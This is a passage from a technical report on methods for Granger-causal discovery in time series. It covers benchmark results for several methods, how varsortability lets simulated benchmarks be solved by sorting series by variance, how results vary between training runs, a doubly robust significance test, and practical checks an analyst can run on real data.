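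CUTS+ did have an advantage when values were missing. With 20% of the values removed at random, its F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.61 for VAR-LiNGAM with the gaps filled with averages. When the highest values were the missing ones, CUTS+ fell to 0.62 and VAR-LiNGAM to 0.50. The other six methods couldn't run on incomplete data.

Kernel methods forecast by comparing the current history with similar histories in the data, so they can fit nonlinear relationships without the hidden units of a neural network. *Constraint- and Score-Based Nonlinear Granger Causality Discovery with Kernels* (Murphy and Benavoli, 2026) shows that two existing kernel versions of Granger causality are closely related and develops new ones. Murphy and Benavoli report that their Gaussian-process method outperforms existing nonlinear methods, but this is another case of developers testing their own method.

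These results don't show that neural methods are generally better or worse than simple ones. In Bi and colleagues' test, the pairwise linear test beat two neural methods on both scores and lost to several others. Lade and colleagues had also found that pairwise Granger causality beat their Mamba readout on a smaller Lorenz-96 system.

Results for the same method can vary widely between studies. On linear data with 100 series, the cMLP had an AUROC of 0.940 in the JRNGC paper but 0.506 in Muhammad and colleagues' test, which is no better than guessing. Its AUPRC in the second test was 0.292, so close to 30% of the possible links were probably real. A penalty that favours few links is poorly suited to such a dense graph.

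### When the scale of the variables gives away the answer

Simulated data can contain clues that real data lack. Suppose three series affect one another within a time step:

x₁ = e₁, x₂ = x₁ + e₂ and x₃ = x₂ + e₃

where each e is independent noise with variance 1. The variances of the series are 1, 2 and 3, because each series adds its own noise to what it receives. Someone could recover the causal order simply by sorting the series by variance. If x₁ were recorded in units ten times smaller, its variance would be 100 and the sorting would fail, although the causes hadn't changed.

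Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald showed in 2021 that this clue can make a benchmark solvable without any causal reasoning. They measured it with varsortability, the share of directed paths that run from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 1 means sorting the variables by variance gives the whole causal order, and 0.5 means sorting gives no information about it.

Ferdous and Gani tested whether the problem also occurs in time series. They added one control that orders the series by variance before fitting a regression, and another that orders them at random. Both controls could use earlier values of any series. They then standardized the data, giving every series the same variance.

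| | Original data | Standardized data |
|---|---|---|
| Varsortability | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| F1 of DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| F1 after sorting by variance | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| F1 with a random order | 0.79 | 0.79 |

So the clue carries over, but only for links within a time step. Time already gives the direction of delayed links, so even a random order scored 0.79. The largest drop from standardizing was on data with seasonal cycles, from 0.79 to 0.46. Standardizing didn't change the scores of PCMCI's linear test, VAR-LiNGAM or the pairwise Granger test, because their results don't depend on the units.

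Most of the neural methods in this report look only for delayed links, so they can't gain from this shortcut in the same way, though scale can still affect which inputs a penalty keeps. Differences in scale aren't a concern with Lorenz-96, because all its variables follow the same equation and so have the same variance over a long recording.

Muhammad and colleagues calculated a varsortability of 0.63 to 0.67 for their simulated data, well below the 0.94 typical of the simulations that Reisach and colleagues criticized. They also multiplied each series by a random number between 0.1 and 10 and got exactly the same AUROC, but this rescaling could not have changed the result because their software standardizes every series before passing it to the network.

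### Would a second training run give the same graph?

Networks with almost identical forecasts can have very different weights, as the three fits of one small network showed, and the recovered graph may vary too. Muhammad and colleagues trained Mask2Cause five times on each CausalTime dataset, changing only the random seed. The AUROC of the squared-error version was 0.90 ± 0.05 on the medical data, 0.89 ± 0.03 on air quality and 0.68 ± 0.04 on traffic.

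Two training runs can get the same score but recover different graphs. In the example with 100 candidates, each run could find 9 of the 10 true links and add 9 false ones. The runs would share at least 8 true links but might share no false ones, so each would report 18 links, with as few as 8 in common.

Some methods' scores vary much more. On simulated financial data, Bi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.688 ± 0.410 for JRNGC. If the second number is a standard deviation, some results must have been worse than guessing. In Ferdous and Gani's linear test, the share of true links that CUTS+ found was 0.87 ± 0.31. That spread reflects differences in graphs and noise as well as training, so it doesn't show how much the result would change in a second run on the same data.

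Scores also vary with how an analyst reads the links from a trained network. On one Lorenz-96 dataset, UnCLe had an AUROC of 0.999 ± 0.002 when a series was shuffled and 0.974 ± 0.082 when it was replaced with zeros.

Mask2Cause lost little accuracy when the threshold for its scores wasn't based on the true number of links. Muhammad and colleagues instead split the scores into a high and a low cluster, which raised the number of errors from 6 to 10 on one Lorenz-96 dataset and from 74 to 81 on the medical data. Both rules recovered the graph exactly on the linear data. Clustering works well when true and false links have clearly different scores, but nobody can check whether they do without the true graph.

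The choice of penalty also mattered little on Lorenz-96, where the AUROC stayed at 1.00 for penalties from 0.0001 to 0.1 and fell only to 0.98 at stronger ones. But the penalties chosen for different datasets ranged from 0.0005 to 1, a factor of 2,000. In Tank and colleagues' demonstration with linear data, increasing the penalty by less than a factor of two turned a graph with false links into an almost perfect one.

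### What a significance test adds

A significance test has a known error rate, unlike a threshold on a network's scores. If the test works properly at the 5% level, it gives a false positive in only 5% of the cases where no link exists. Hui, Liu and Song (2025) developed such a test for neural networks in *Deep learning based doubly robust test for Granger causality*.

An analyst could test whether x Granger-causes y by training a network to forecast y from y's past and checking whether the network's errors are related to x's past. If x adds nothing, a perfect network's errors would be unrelated to x's past, but a real network's errors still contain some of y's own pattern, which may be related to x.

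Suppose x and y both have variance 1, the errors still contain 0.1 times the last value of y, and the last value of x is 0.5 times the last value of y, plus noise. The average product of the error and the last value of x is then 0.05 instead of zero. With 1,000 observations, this average typically varies by about 0.03 by chance, so 0.05 isn't very unusual. With 2,000 observations, it varies by only about 0.02, and the test will often report a link that doesn't exist. More data makes the problem worse unless the network improves fast enough.

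A second network reduces this bias by learning to predict x's past from y's past. The test then uses only the part of x's past that this network fails to predict. If the network estimates the relation as 0.4 instead of 0.5, that part still contains 0.1 times y, and the average product falls to 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The test is doubly robust in the sense that the remaining bias depends on the product of the two networks' errors, so it is small even if neither network is very accurate.

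To detect nonlinear relationships, the full test replaces x with 20 pairs of wave-shaped functions of the two pasts and takes the largest result. To find out how large a result chance could produce, Hui and colleagues multiply the individual terms by random numbers with an average of zero and repeat this 1,000 times, which doesn't require retraining the networks.

In simulations with no link, the test gave false alarms in 3.8% to 5.9% of cases, close to the intended 5%. With five lags, the version with only one network had a false alarm rate of 15.1% with 1,000 observations and 32.1% with 2,000.

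The test also found real links more often than an older kernel-based test. In one simulation with five lags and 500 observations, it detected the link 87% of the time, compared with 23% for the older test. Some of this gap arises because the older test was too conservative in that setting, with a false-alarm rate well below 5%. On a harder nonlinear example, the new test detected 41% of links with 500 observations and 75% with 1,000.

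Hui and colleagues applied it to daily prices and trading volumes for three stock indices between 2019 and 2024. Past price changes helped forecast trading volume for the S&P 500 in all three periods, though in one of them only with four or more lags. They found no link in either direction for Japan's Nikkei 225.

This significance test handles only two series and only effects on the average, so it doesn't solve the previous section's problems with indirect links, hidden common causes and effects on the variance. A 5% error rate also applies to each link separately, so testing the 90 absent links in the earlier example would still produce four or five false links on average, unless the analyst used a stricter significance level.

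### Checks on real data

An analyst without the true graph can still measure some of a method's errors, for example by breaking the links on purpose and running the method again. Shifting each series by a different large number of steps, and wrapping the end around to the start, keeps the pattern within each series but destroys the timing between them. Shuffling individual values would also destroy the pattern within each series, making the check too easy to pass. If the whole procedure reports 18 links on the real data and 9 on the shifted data, about half of the 18 could be due to chance or to the method's settings.

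The shifted data are also useful for testing whether a method finds links that an analyst adds, because they contain no others. The analyst can add 0.4 times the previous value of x to y, run the method, and repeat with weaker links to learn how strong a link must be for the method to find it. The analyst can instead simulate a hidden common cause by adding the same random series to x after one step and to y after two. If the method then reports a link from x to y, it would make the same mistake with a real hidden common cause.

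Repeated fits should vary both the seed and the data. Changing the seed shows how much the graph depends on training, and using separate stretches of the recording shows how much it depends on the sample. Counting how often each link returns is more useful than averaging the scores. A link that returns every time can still be false, since a network trained on barometer readings to predict the weather would use them in every run even though barometers don't cause the weather.

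It also takes little work to run a conditional linear Granger test on the same data and to repeat the analysis with standardized series. There is little reason to prefer the neural network's graph if the network doesn't forecast new data better than the linear model. Links that change when the series are standardized depend on the units of measurement.
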